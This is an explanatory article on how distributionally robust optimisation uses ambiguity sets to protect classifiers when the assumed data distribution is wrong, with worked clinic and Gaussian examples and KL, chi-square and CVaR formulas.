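# Robustness to model misspecification: how ambiguity sets protect a classifier when its assumed data model is wrong

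## What does it mean for a classifier's assumed data model to be wrong?

Model misspecification is a mismatch between the distribution a learning method assumes and the distribution the data actually follow. It matters for classification because all training starts from an assumed distribution. Often this is the training sample itself, treated as if it were the whole population. Otherwise it is a model fitted to the sample, such as one bell curve per class. Neither is ever exactly right, so distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a classifier against a set of distributions around the assumed one.

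### Classifiers and risk

A classifier is a function g that takes an observation x, usually a list of measurements, and returns a label y from a finite set, such as "ill" or "healthy". The same measurements can go with different labels on different occasions. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, give the example of a dehydrated patient, who may have drunk too little in hot weather or may have severe diarrhoea. The theory therefore treats the pair (X, Y) as random, with a joint distribution P. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each prediction, and the risk of a classifier is its expected loss:

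R(P, g) = E_P[ℓ(g(X), Y)]

The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk under this loss is the probability of error.

If the learner (the person or algorithm that chooses the classifier) knew P, the best choice would be to predict the more probable label at each x. With labels 0 and 1, this means predicting 1 exactly when P(Y = 1 | X = x) exceeds one half. This rule is the Bayes classifier for P, and Devroye and colleagues prove that no other rule has a lower probability of error.

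Suppose a clinic screens for a disease with one blood reading, which is low for 50% of patients, middle for 30% and high for 20%. The disease is present in 10%, 40% and 80% of these groups, respectively. The Bayes classifier flags only the high readings. It misses the ill patients in the other two groups and wrongly flags the healthy ones with high readings, so its risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.21, the lowest possible with this reading alone.

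The clinic does not know these percentages, but it has records of n past patients. The usual approach is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the classifier with the smallest average loss on those records, (1/n) Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ). This average is the risk under a distribution that puts weight 1/n on each past patient, so ERM is the right choice for a learner who assumes the population has exactly that distribution.

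In practice ERM seldom uses the zero-one loss, because a small change to the classifier's parameters usually leaves the error count unchanged, so the gradient is zero and an optimiser can't use it to improve the classifier. Training uses a smooth surrogate loss instead, and the most common is the logistic loss. For a classifier that predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of a score s, this loss is log(1 + exp(−ys)). It is 0.13 for a correct prediction with a score of size 2, 2.13 for a wrong prediction with a score of the same size, and about 10 for a wrong prediction with a score of size 10, though the zero-one loss counts the two errors equally. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, regard the error count as truer to the spirit of the task and the logistic fit as an approximation that takes less computation. Minimising the two losses can produce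 different classifiers.

### Where the assumption fails

The trouble can come from five places. They differ in what more data of the same kind would do about them.

| Source of the trouble | What fails to match what | Effect of more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Finite sample | The sample and the distribution it came from | The gap closes |
| Shift | The training distribution and the deployment distribution | The gap stays |
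| Fitted family of the wrong shape | The best member of the family and the true distribution | The fit settles on a wrong member |
| Contaminated training data | The records and the facts | The learner grows surer of a wrong answer |
| Too small a set of classifiers | The best classifier in the set and the Bayes classifier | The gap stays |

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, sort errors in the assumed data model by when they arise. Finite samples and distribution shifts do their harm after the learner has chosen the classifier, when it is applied to new data. Contamination happens earlier, while someone is generating or collecting the data, so it is already present when the learner chooses. The learner prepares for the worst against errors still to come, but can hope to undo contamination, which is why the remedy for contamination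 is optimistic. A model family of the wrong shape belongs with the later errors, because the data are sound but the learner misrepresents them, and the harm appears when the classifier is used.

The finite sample is the mildest of the five. Say the clinic has 20 records: ten low readings with one ill patient, six middle readings with four ill, and four high readings with three ill. ERM now flags the middle readings as well as the high ones. This rule makes 4 errors on the 20 records, a rate of 20%, which is below the best possible rule's true risk of 21%. But its own true risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.27. Among six patients with middle readings, four or more are ill about 18% of the time. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that, on average, the sample risk of the rule ERM chooses is no higher than the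 best possible risk, and its true risk is no lower. The sample risk of any one classifier, fixed in advance, is an unbiased estimate of its true risk, but the minimum over many classifiers tends to be too low because chance in the sample affects which classifier is chosen. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

The curse shrinks as the number of records, n, grows. For ERM with the zero-one loss, Devroye and colleagues show that, for any distribution, the probability that the chosen classifier's error exceeds the best in its set by more than ε is at most 8(n^V + 1)exp(−nε²/128). Here V, the VC dimension, measures how rich the set of classifiers is. With ε = 0.1 and V = 3, the value for all possible rules on the clinic's three readings, the bound is above 1, and so uninformative, until n passes half a million. It does go to zero as n grows, but more records do not remove the remaining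 four sources of trouble in this way.

Contamination is the clearest case. If the laboratory records half of its positive cases as negative, the disease will seem to be present in 40% of patients with high readings, so ERM will flag nobody. The true risk of flagging nobody is 33%. ERM would make the same choice even with a million more records from the same laboratory.

The last row of the table concerns the classifiers and would apply even if the learner had the distribution exactly right. Learners search a limited set, such as all linear rules, and the best member of the set typically has a higher error than the Bayes classifier. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that large neural networks have not eliminated this problem, even though they can approximate almost any function, because doing so would also require every relevant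 feature to be available and free of measurement error. In many applications this requirement is not met, and a flexible classifier cannot make up for a missing feature.

### Covariate shift and Y|X shift

Any joint distribution can be written as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) is how the labels depend on the input. A change in P(X) alone is a covariate shift, while a change in P(Y | X) is a Y|X shift, which some authors call concept shift.

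Suppose the clinic opens a branch in a town where 20% of patients have low readings, 70% middle and 10% high, while the disease is as common within each group as before. This is a covariate shift. The best rule is still to flag only the high readings, but its risk rises from 21% to 32% because more patients fall in the middle group, which is hard to classify. Suppose instead that the readings keep their original frequencies, but a new strain raises the share of ill patients among the middle readings from 40% to 60%. This is a Y|X shift. The old rule is no longer the best, because its risk is now 27%, while a rule that flags both middle and high readings has a risk of 21%.

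Covariate shift can call for a different classifier when the learner must choose from a restricted set. Suppose the clinic may only separate low readings from the rest, which rules out the Bayes classifier. At the original site, flagging everyone whose reading is not low has a risk of 27%, against 33% for flagging nobody. In the new town, flagging nobody is better, with a risk of 38% against 46%. The best classifier in the restricted set depends on which inputs are common, because the learner has to accept extra errors on some of them.

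Real shifts tend to mix the two. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American online retailer that wanted to predict churn, meaning that a new customer would not buy again within a year. The training data covered customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the company launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, though its earlier offers had never exceeded 20% off, and it later used the model on customers who arrived from October 2013 onwards. Duan and colleagues report that the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random churner above a random customer who stayed, fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network. It fell from 0.736 to 0.686 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

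The new customers had different features, which is covariate shift. The relationship between features and churn also changed. Large discounts offered by email were associated with more churn before the promotion and less churn after it. The evidence for this reversal is indirect, since it comes from comparing how each feature affected the predictions of two models, one fitted to each period. The fall in AUROC also reflects both shifts together. Still, a change in the mix of customers alone would not easily explain why one of the ten most influential features reversed sign.

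No amount of 2012 data would have revealed any of this. *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (2021) shows more generally that, as the sample grows without limit, the learner learns the training distribution perfectly but still faces ambiguity about the deployment distribution, knowing at most how far away it is. The problem is especially severe for Y|X shifts in tabular data because, as *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) stresses, the training data may offer little insight into how the labels will behave elsewhere.

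### A fitted family of the wrong shape

Many classifiers come from a model of the data. The learner picks a family of distributions p_θ(x, y), for instance a Gaussian for each class, fits the parameter θ by maximum likelihood, and then uses the Bayes classifier of the fitted member. Statisticians call this the generative approach. If the true distribution is not in the family, the obvious worry is that the fit might converge to nothing in particular. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber, gave conditions under which it has a well-defined limit: the member of the family closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

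KL(P ‖ p_θ) = E_P[log p(X, Y) − log p_θ(X, Y)]

where p is the density of the true distribution P. The reason is short. Maximum likelihood maximises the average of log p_θ over the sample, and as the sample grows this average approaches E_P[log p_θ(X, Y)]. That quantity equals E_P[log p(X, Y)] minus the KL divergence. Its first term does not involve θ, so the θ that maximises the likelihood in the limit is the θ that minimises the divergence.

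This result is reassuring for someone who wants to describe the data. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) calls the estimator a reasonable choice for a user with no prior information about the true model, partly for this reason. The result is much less reassuring for classification, because the KL divergence depends on the whole density, while classification depends only on whether P(Y = 1 | X = x) is above or below one half.

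Even with unlimited, fully labelled data, a wrong model can produce a much worse classifier than the best possible one. Suppose two equally common classes are Gaussian, with means at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and both have a standard deviation of 3 in the horizontal direction and 0.5 in the vertical. The vertical coordinate nearly separates the classes, while the horizontal one is mostly noise. If the assumed model is a round Gaussian for each class, maximum likelihood finds the right means and a single averaged spread, which gives both coordinates equal weight. The resulting boundary is the diagonal through the origin, with an error of about 26%. The Bayes classifier, whose boundary is an almost horizontal line, has an error of about 2%. The round family could have produced that better line, because two round Gaussians with suitably misplaced means have exactly this boundary. But they describe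 the data badly, so maximum likelihood does not select them. *Markov Property in Generative Classifiers* (2018) reports the same weakness for naive Bayes, a model that treats the features as independent within each class. There too, maximum likelihood can miss the best decision rule even when the family contains it.

Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, also fitted round Gaussians to two horizontally stretched classes, with 200 points in each, and got a more extreme result, a boundary at right angles to the correct one. Only two points per class had labels, so the shape of the unlabelled data almost entirely determined the fit. Ordinary labelled data would probably not give quite so bad a result.

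The natural response to a wrong data model is discriminative training, which fits the decision rule directly without modeling the data, as logistic regression does. Ng and Jordan prove that, with enough data, the discriminative partner of a generative classifier has an error at least as low, because direct training converges to the best rule in a set that also contains the generative fit. The proof covers training that minimizes the error count, which logistic regression only approximates with its surrogate loss. Under some conditions, though, the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features. On 15 standard datasets, Ng and Jordan found broadly the pattern they predicted, with naive Bayes often ahead on small samples and logistic regression catching up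 or overtaking it on larger ones. A wrong model can therefore be useful when data are scarce. Direct training avoids only the assumption about the family of distributions, and still assumes that the training sample represents future patients or customers.

In most of these cases the learner knows that its assumed distribution is wrong. The clinic knows that 20 records are few, the retailer could guess that a new promotion would bring in different customers, and nobody believes that a class of patients is exactly Gaussian. But the learner doesn't know the direction of the error, or it would correct the model. It therefore has to choose a classifier knowing at most roughly how far the assumed distribution is from the true one.

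## How does training against a set of distributions protect a classifier?

A learner who knows roughly how far the assumed distribution may be from the truth can train against every distribution within that distance. These distributions form the ambiguity set, U, and the limit on the distance is its radius. DRO chooses the classifier g that solves

min_g max_{Q ∈ U} R(Q, g)

where R(Q, g) is the risk of g under the distribution Q. The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of g. With a radius of zero the set contains only the assumed distribution. If that is the training sample, DRO is the same as ERM.

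### The problem as a game

The formula describes a game in which the learner picks a classifier, and an imaginary adversary then picks the distribution in U under which that classifier has the highest risk. The game is zero-sum because the learner's loss is the adversary's gain. The adversary is only a way to find the worst case the learner has to prepare for.

Suppose the clinic with one blood reading suspects that the new strain has arrived. It believes only that between 40% and 60% of patients with middle readings are ill, and it trusts its other figures. Its ambiguity set has one distribution for each share in that range. Any rule's risk is linear in this share, so the adversary only needs to compare 40% and 60% to find the worst case.

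| Rule | Risk if 40% of the middle group are ill | Risk if 60% are ill | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag high readings only | 21% | 27% | 27% |
| Flag middle and high readings | 27% | 21% | 27% |
| Flag high readings, and toss a coin for each middle one | 24% | 24% | 24% |

The coin-tossing rule has the lowest worst-case risk because the adversary cannot raise its risk by moving to either end. A clinic might reasonably refuse to decide by coin toss, in which case the lowest worst-case risk it can achieve is 27%.

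The order of moves also matters if the clinic must use a fixed rule. If the adversary had to commit first, it would choose a share of 50%. The clinic would then be wrong about half of the middle group whatever it did, and its risk would be 24%. When the adversary moves second, the risk is three percentage points higher. If the clinic can randomize its decisions, the order doesn't affect the risk.

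### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the true distribution P belongs to U. The maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any one member, so for every classifier g

R(P, g) ≤ max_{Q ∈ U} R(Q, g)

The learner can compute the right-hand side of the inequality before deployment, without knowing which member of the set is the true distribution. The inequality holds for any classifier, including the one ERM would choose, and DRO picks the classifier with the lowest right-hand side. The coin-tossing clinic can promise a risk of at most 24% wherever in its range the true share lies. ERM gives no such guarantee, because of the optimizer's curse. Kuhn and colleagues write that robust solutions "under-promise and over-deliver", while ordinary ones do the reverse.

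The guarantee limits the robust classifier's risk, but it does not make that classifier better than the ordinary one under P. If the new strain never arrives, the clinic that tosses a coin has a risk of 24%, compared with 21% under its old rule.

The bound also applies to the training loss, which is normally a surrogate for classification error. Under the logistic loss, a wrong prediction has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the error rate is at most the logistic risk divided by 0.69. A worst-case logistic risk of 0.2 guarantees an error rate of at most 29% on every distribution in the set. The actual error rate is usually well below that, because many mistakes have a loss above 0.69 and correct predictions also add to the risk.

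The learner must also find the distribution in the set with the highest risk. Methods for training neural networks often search for it with gradient steps, which can stop at a distribution that is not the worst. The learner then underestimates the worst-case risk, and the true risk can be higher than the estimate.

If P lies outside U, the inequality may not hold. Suppose the clinic trusted that 80% of patients with high readings are ill, but the share falls to 40%. The coin-tossing rule then has a risk of 32%, above the 24% the clinic promised.

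When the true distribution lies outside the set, the risk for some losses grows only gradually with its distance from the set. Kuhn and colleagues show that a fixed classifier's risk differs between two distributions by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them. This distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, and L is the steepest rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves. A distribution that lies δ beyond the edge of the set can therefore raise the risk at most Lδ above the worst case within the set. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, L is the length of the weight vector if only the features move. The zero-one loss jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite L and no such bound.

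### The least favourable distribution

In the clinic's game, the adversary's best opening move was a share of 50%. This is the least favourable distribution, the member of the set under which even the best classifier does worst. Together with the coin-tossing rule it forms a saddle point, meaning a pair (g*, Q*) such that for every classifier g and every Q in U

R(Q, g*) ≤ R(Q*, g*) ≤ R(Q*, g)

By the left-hand inequality, no distribution in the ambiguity set gives g* a higher risk than Q* does, so the worst-case risk of g* is R(Q*, g*). Any other classifier g has a worst-case risk of at least R(Q*, g), which is no lower than R(Q*, g*) by the right-hand inequality. Therefore g* solves the min-max problem.

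If the learner can choose any classifier, the right-hand inequality implies that g* is the Bayes classifier for Q*. DRO then gives the same result as ordinary training on Q*, a harder population. The learner can therefore inspect a robust classifier by looking at the population for which it is optimal.

A Bayes classifier for Q* is not necessarily robust. Half of the middle group are ill under Q*, so every way of classifying that group has the same risk, and flagging only the high readings is also a Bayes classifier. Its worst-case risk is still 27%, compared with 24% for the coin-tossing rule. A distribution can also be a worst case for the robust classifier without being least favourable. The coin-tossing rule has a risk of 24% whatever share of the middle group is ill, so a share of 40% is as bad for it as 50%, but a clinic that knew the share was 40% could lower its risk by using a different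 rule.

Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023) illustrated this difference with images in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They computed one distribution that was only a worst case for the robust classifier and another that was least favourable. The altered images from the first could deceive only the algorithm, while those from the second could also deceive a human. This is probably because a least favourable distribution has to be hard for every classifier the learner could choose, so the adversary has to blur the real difference between the classes rather than just exploit one classifier's weaknesses.

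A saddle point does not always exist. For example, the clinic has none if it does not randomize its decisions. Shafiee and colleagues prove that one exists for sets that limit the cost of moving probability mass, if the possible parameter values form a convex set, the loss is convex in the parameters, and some technical conditions hold, such as one that rules out infinite risks. Logistic regression satisfies both convexity requirements, but a neural network does not because its loss is not convex in the weights. The guarantee still holds for a network, since its derivation does not use a saddle point, but there may be no single distribution for which the robust network is the best choice.

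In two-class problems, each class often has its own ambiguity set. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) explains that the task then reduces to finding the pair of distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. The robust classifier is the likelihood-ratio rule for that pair, which compares how probable the observation is under each distribution. It has the same form as the ordinary rule and can often replace it directly. But if the two sets overlap, in the worst case both classes have the same distribution, and no classifier can do better than guessing when the classes are equally common.

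### An example with 101 features

An assumed data model has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, whose features are independent Gaussians with variance 1. In class +1, feature 1 has mean 1.5 and each of 100 weak features has mean 0.3. In class −1, the means have the opposite sign. The Bayes classifier for this model predicts the sign of the score m·x, where m is the vector of class +1 means. For an item from class +1, the score has mean ‖m‖² = 1.5² + 100 × 0.3² = 11.25 and standard deviation ‖m‖ = 3.354. The classifier is therefore right with probability Φ(11.25/3.354) = Φ(3.354) = 99.96%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

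Now let the adversary shift each class mean by up to 0.3 in every coordinate. Against a linear classifier with weights w, its best move is to push every feature towards the other class, by 0.3 in the direction that hurts. This lowers the mean score by 0.3 Σ|wᵢ| and leaves the spread as it was, so the worst-case accuracy is

Φ((w·m − 0.3 Σ|wᵢ|) / ‖w‖)

For the ordinary classifier, w = m and the weights sum to 31.5. The mean score falls from 11.25 to 11.25 − 9.45 = 1.8, and accuracy falls to Φ(1.8/3.354) = Φ(0.537) = 70.4%. Most of this drop comes from the weak features, which supply 9 of the 11.25 points of the mean score under the assumed model. After the shift, their means are zero in both classes, so they add nothing to the mean score but still contribute most of the noise.

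Because all the means are positive, no robust weight should be negative, and the fraction inside Φ becomes Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − 0.3) / ‖w‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this fraction is largest when each weight is proportional to mᵢ − 0.3, or zero where that difference is not positive. Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding, which moves every mean towards zero by 0.3 and stops at zero. Feature 1 keeps a weight of 1.2 and all 100 weak features get a weight of 0, so the robust classifier is the sign of feature 1. Its accuracy is Φ(1.5) = 93.3% on the assumed model and Φ(1.2) = 88.5% at the worst shift.

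The derivation considered only linear classifiers, but the saddle point shows that no other kind has a higher worst-case accuracy. Let Q* be the distribution with class means ±(1.2, 0, …, 0), which the adversary reaches by shifting every feature by the full 0.3. The Bayes classifier for Q* is the sign of feature 1, and its accuracy is 88.5%. Under any other distribution in the set, the mean of feature 1 is at least 1.2 from zero on the correct side in both classes, so this rule is at least 88.5% accurate there too. Both saddle-point inequalities therefore hold.

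| Classifier | Assumed model | Worst shift in the set | Feature 1 turns into pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.96% | 70.4% | 99.6% |
| Robust | 93.3% | 88.5% | 50% |

Protecting a classifier against one kind of error can leave it more exposed to another. In the last column, the instrument that measures feature 1 has failed, so the feature's mean is zero in both classes. This shift of 1.5 in one coordinate is well outside the ambiguity set. The robust classifier puts all its weight on feature 1 and can now only guess, while the ordinary classifier's performance hardly changes.

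The worst shift in the set requires all 101 features to move together in the direction that hurts the classifier. If each feature instead moved by 0.3 in a random direction, the ordinary classifier would still be about 99.9% accurate on average. Shifts with a common cause are more worrying. If a recalibration lowered every reading by 0.3 for both classes, the ordinary classifier would be about 85% accurate and the robust one about 92%. Whether the robust classifier is the better choice depends on how likely such coordinated shifts are, which DRO does not take into account.

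The outcome depends heavily on the shape of the set. Suppose the adversary may shift each class mean by any vector of Euclidean length at most ρ. The most damaging shift is then parallel to w. It lowers the mean score by ρ‖w‖, and the worst-case accuracy becomes Φ(w·m/‖w‖ − ρ). Because the penalty ρ is the same for every w, the robust classifier has the same weights as the ordinary one.

This is true even when the Euclidean set is large enough to contain every shift of 0.3 per coordinate, which takes a radius of 0.3 × √101 = 3.01. A learner who adopts this larger set to be safe ends up with the ordinary classifier, whose accuracy under the worst per-coordinate shift is 70.4% instead of 88.5%. The larger set gives less protection against per-coordinate shifts because the learner must also prepare for large shifts in feature 1 alone.

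*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives the general rule, simplified from earlier work. For classes with means ±m and covariance Σ, the robust weights are Σ⁻¹(m − z), where z is the allowed shift that brings the two classes closest together. The paper's adversary moves each data point rather than the class means, but the worst move against a linear classifier is the same for every point in a class, so the result is the same as shifting the means. The paper also shows that two problems that are equally hard for the ordinary classifier can differ greatly in robustness. Its example, with 100 features, compares a problem in which every feature has mean 0.6 with one in which a single feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean 0. The classes are equally far apart in both. If the adversary may move each feature by 0.6, no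 classifier can get below 50% error on the first problem, while the best error on the second is about 3 in 100 million.

A per-coordinate limit can also leave the classifier unchanged, but only in narrow circumstances. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) worked out exactly when the robust classifier for equally common Gaussian classes is also the Bayes classifier for the assumed model. If the features are independent within each class, the two match only if every informative feature has a mean of the same size, no smaller than the limit. They consider such symmetry unimaginable in practice.

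### Where the idea came from

The min-max rule is older than the idea of a neighbourhood around a model. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, Wald defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper. His article *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions, which also cover losses that take only the values 0 and 1. In his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician knows only that the true distribution belongs to a given class, such as all normal distributions, and the decision problem becomes a zero-sum game. The class contains every distribution the statistician considers possible and does not need an assumed distribution at its centre.

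Operations researchers usually trace DRO to Herbert Scarf. His 1958 RAND paper, *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, is about how much of an item to buy ahead of future demand. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Scarf specified only the mean and variance of demand and planned for the worst distribution with those values. His problem was a stocking decision, with no labels to predict.

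Huber (1965) brought this approach to classification in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*. Huber studied how to decide which of two distributions produced a series of observations when the true distribution is only close to one of them. The standard test multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations, so a single extreme value can outweigh all the others. Suppose the two distributions are Gaussian with variance 1 and means of +1 and −1. A reading x then adds 2x to the logarithm of the product. Ten readings of −1 add −20, and one faulty reading of 12 adds +24, which reverses the decision. Huber capped each ratio at fixed upper and lower limits. With a cap of ±3 on the logarithm, the same eleven readings give −17. Huber proved that the capped test is minimax for two kinds of neighbourhood around the assumed distributions. The test protects against bad values in the observations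 being classified and involves no training data.

Fauß and colleagues recount that Huber and Strassen extended the theory in 1973 by tying minimax tests to the existence of least favourable pairs for a much larger class of sets. Huber and Strassen wanted a single pair that is least favourable for every sample size and every decision threshold, but some natural sets have no such pair. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that minimax robust tests do not always exist for sets based on the KL divergence.

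Economists reached a similar position through control theory. *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) describes a decision maker who has an approximating model and fears that the data come from some unknown perturbation of it. The paper connects this fear to an existing economic theory in which people unsure of the probabilities judge each option by its worst case over a set of distributions. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) applies the approach to asset prices and macroeconomic policy. As in Huber's test, but not in Wald's class, the set is centred on an assumed model that the decision maker doubts.

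Early work on DRO mostly followed Scarf and defined the ambiguity set by means, variances and similar summaries. Very different distributions can share these summaries, so the set always contains implausible members, however much data the learner has. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann describe how this led researchers in the 2010s to define sets by distance from a reference distribution, typically the training sample. Such a set can shrink as the sample grows. In machine learning, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed in 2009 that some common penalties on large weights are equivalent to training against a worst case. Adversarial training also trains against a worst case, by fitting the model to individual data points that an adversary has altered to mislead it.

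## What does the classifier learn when the adversary may only reweight the data?

When the assumed distribution is the training sample, the simplest adversary changes only the weight of each example. The classifier must then do well on populations made of the same examples in different proportions, and training gives more weight to examples with high losses.

### Sets defined by density ratios

An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions by their density ratio. In a sample of n examples each one starts with weight 1/n, so if the adversary gives example i the weight pᵢ, its density ratio is npᵢ. The divergence is

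D_f(p) = (1/n) Σ f(npᵢ)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so unchanged weights have a divergence of zero. With f(t) = t log t this is the KL divergence, Σ pᵢ log(npᵢ). With f(t) = (t − 1)² it is the Pearson chi-square divergence. The ambiguity set, often called an f-divergence ball, contains every distribution whose divergence from the sample is at most the radius r.

An example outside the sample starts with weight zero, so giving it any weight makes the density ratio infinite. For the KL and chi-square divergences, f grows faster than its argument, so the divergence becomes infinite too. The adversary can therefore only reweight the sampled examples, however large the finite radius.

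Other divergences are less strict. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the total variation distance, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, stays finite when the adversary adds new examples. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary can move 5% of the probability to any input. If inputs can be arbitrarily large, the logistic loss of any linear classifier with non-zero weights is unbounded, so its worst-case risk would be infinite. Researchers therefore usually forbid the adversary from adding new examples.

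### The worst case for a KL set

Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i. The adversary chooses the weights pᵢ that maximise Σ pᵢℓᵢ while keeping KL(p), the divergence of the weights from the sample, at or below r. This problem reduces to a search over one number, λ, even when there are a million examples and so a million weights.

Take any λ > 0. For all weights in the set, r − KL(p) is at least zero, so

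Σ pᵢℓᵢ ≤ Σ pᵢℓᵢ + λ(r − KL(p))

Here λ works as a price per unit of divergence. To find the largest value of the right-hand side, let A = (1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) and consider the weights

qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / (nA)

which sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives ℓᵢ = λ log(nqᵢ) + λ log A. Substituting this for ℓᵢ turns the right-hand side into

λr + λ log A − λ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The last sum is the KL divergence of p from q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. The right-hand side is therefore at most λr + λ log A, and no distribution in the set has a higher risk than that. If λ is such that KL(q) is exactly r, then q itself belongs to the set and its risk equals the bound. So

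worst-case risk = min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

where E is the average over the sample, and the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ).

Suppose a classifier has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.3 on four examples. It gets the first three right and the last wrong, with a score of size 2.2 on the last. At λ = 1 the exponentials of the losses are 1.11, 1.22, 1.49 and 9.97, which add up to 13.79. The last example gets 9.97/13.79 = 72% of the weight instead of 25%, and the mean loss rises from 0.75 to 1.73. The divergence of these weights is 0.49, so they are the worst case for a radius of 0.49. The formula gives the same mean loss, 0.49 + log(13.79/4) = 1.73.

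| λ | Radius | Weight of the last example | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 | 34% | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 72% | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 95% | 2.20 |

When the radius is at least log 4 ≈ 1.39, the adversary can put all the weight on the last example. The worst-case risk is then 2.3, and a larger radius does not increase it.

### The effect on the classifier

A small change to the classifier also shifts the worst-case weights qᵢ, but because those weights already maximise the risk, their shift has no first-order effect on it. The gradient of the worst-case risk is therefore Σ qᵢ∇ℓᵢ, the ordinary gradient on a reweighted sample. Each step of robust training is thus a step of ERM in which hard examples count for more.

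In the example of the clinic with one blood reading, suppose the assumed distribution has the original figures, with the disease present in 10%, 40% and 80% of patients with low, middle and high readings. The classifier may give each reading any score s and is trained with the logistic loss. Under ERM, the best score for a group in which a share p is ill is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

At λ = 1, the robust classifier minimises the average of exp(ℓ). Since exp(ℓ) is 1 + e⁻ˢ for an ill patient and 1 + eˢ for a healthy one, the group's average is 1 + pe⁻ˢ + (1 − p)eˢ. This is lowest at s = ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is half the ERM score. The resulting scores correspond to disease probabilities of 25%, 45% and 67%. These are also the shares of ill patients in the least favourable distribution, which has a divergence of about 0.058 from the assumed one.

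| Classifier | Logistic risk, assumed distribution | Worst-case logistic risk, radius 0.058 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.465 | 0.676 |
| Robust | 0.511 | 0.620 |

The robust classifier is less confident and has a lower worst-case logistic risk, but it flags the same patients because halving a score does not change its sign. A reweighting adversary often changes only a classifier's confidence, not its labels, and there is a theorem to this effect for the zero-one loss.

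### Capped weights

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the largest α fraction of the losses. It is the worst-case risk when the adversary may choose any weights up to 1/(αn), which is 1/α times the original weight of 1/n. In the example with four losses and α = ½, the adversary gives the maximum weight of ½ to each of the two highest losses, so the CVaR is (0.4 + 2.3)/2 = 1.35. These allowed weights also form an f-divergence set, with f equal to zero for density ratios up to 1/α and infinite above.

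Putting all the weight on a group that makes up a fifth of patients gives a density ratio of 5 inside the group and 0 outside it. The cap for CVaR with α = 0.2 therefore allows every group of at least that size, including groups that nobody has recorded. If this CVaR equals 0.5, the average loss in each of these groups is at most 0.5. The bound can be pessimistic because the set also allows all the weight to fall on the hardest fifth of cases, which may not resemble any real population.

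CVaR has a dual formula as well, which Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use as a starting point:

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/(αn)) Σ max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) }

Examples with losses below the threshold η have no influence on the classifier. Under a KL set, every example keeps some weight, however small its loss.

### Small radii and the variance of the loss

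For the chi-square set the worst case has a simple form. Let m be the mean loss and sd its standard deviation over the sample. The extra risk from reweighting is Σ pᵢℓᵢ − m = Σ (pᵢ − 1/n)(ℓᵢ − m). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most √r × sd, with equality when each change in weight is proportional to ℓᵢ − m. So

worst-case risk = m + √r × sd

as long as none of these weights is negative. The four losses have a standard deviation of 0.90. At a chi-square radius of 1 the weights are 7%, 10%, 15% and 68%, and the worst-case risk is 1.65. Beyond a radius of 1.92 the formula would give the first example a negative weight. At a radius of 4 it gives 2.55, though no reweighting can push the risk above the largest loss, 2.3. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the formula is always at least an upper bound.

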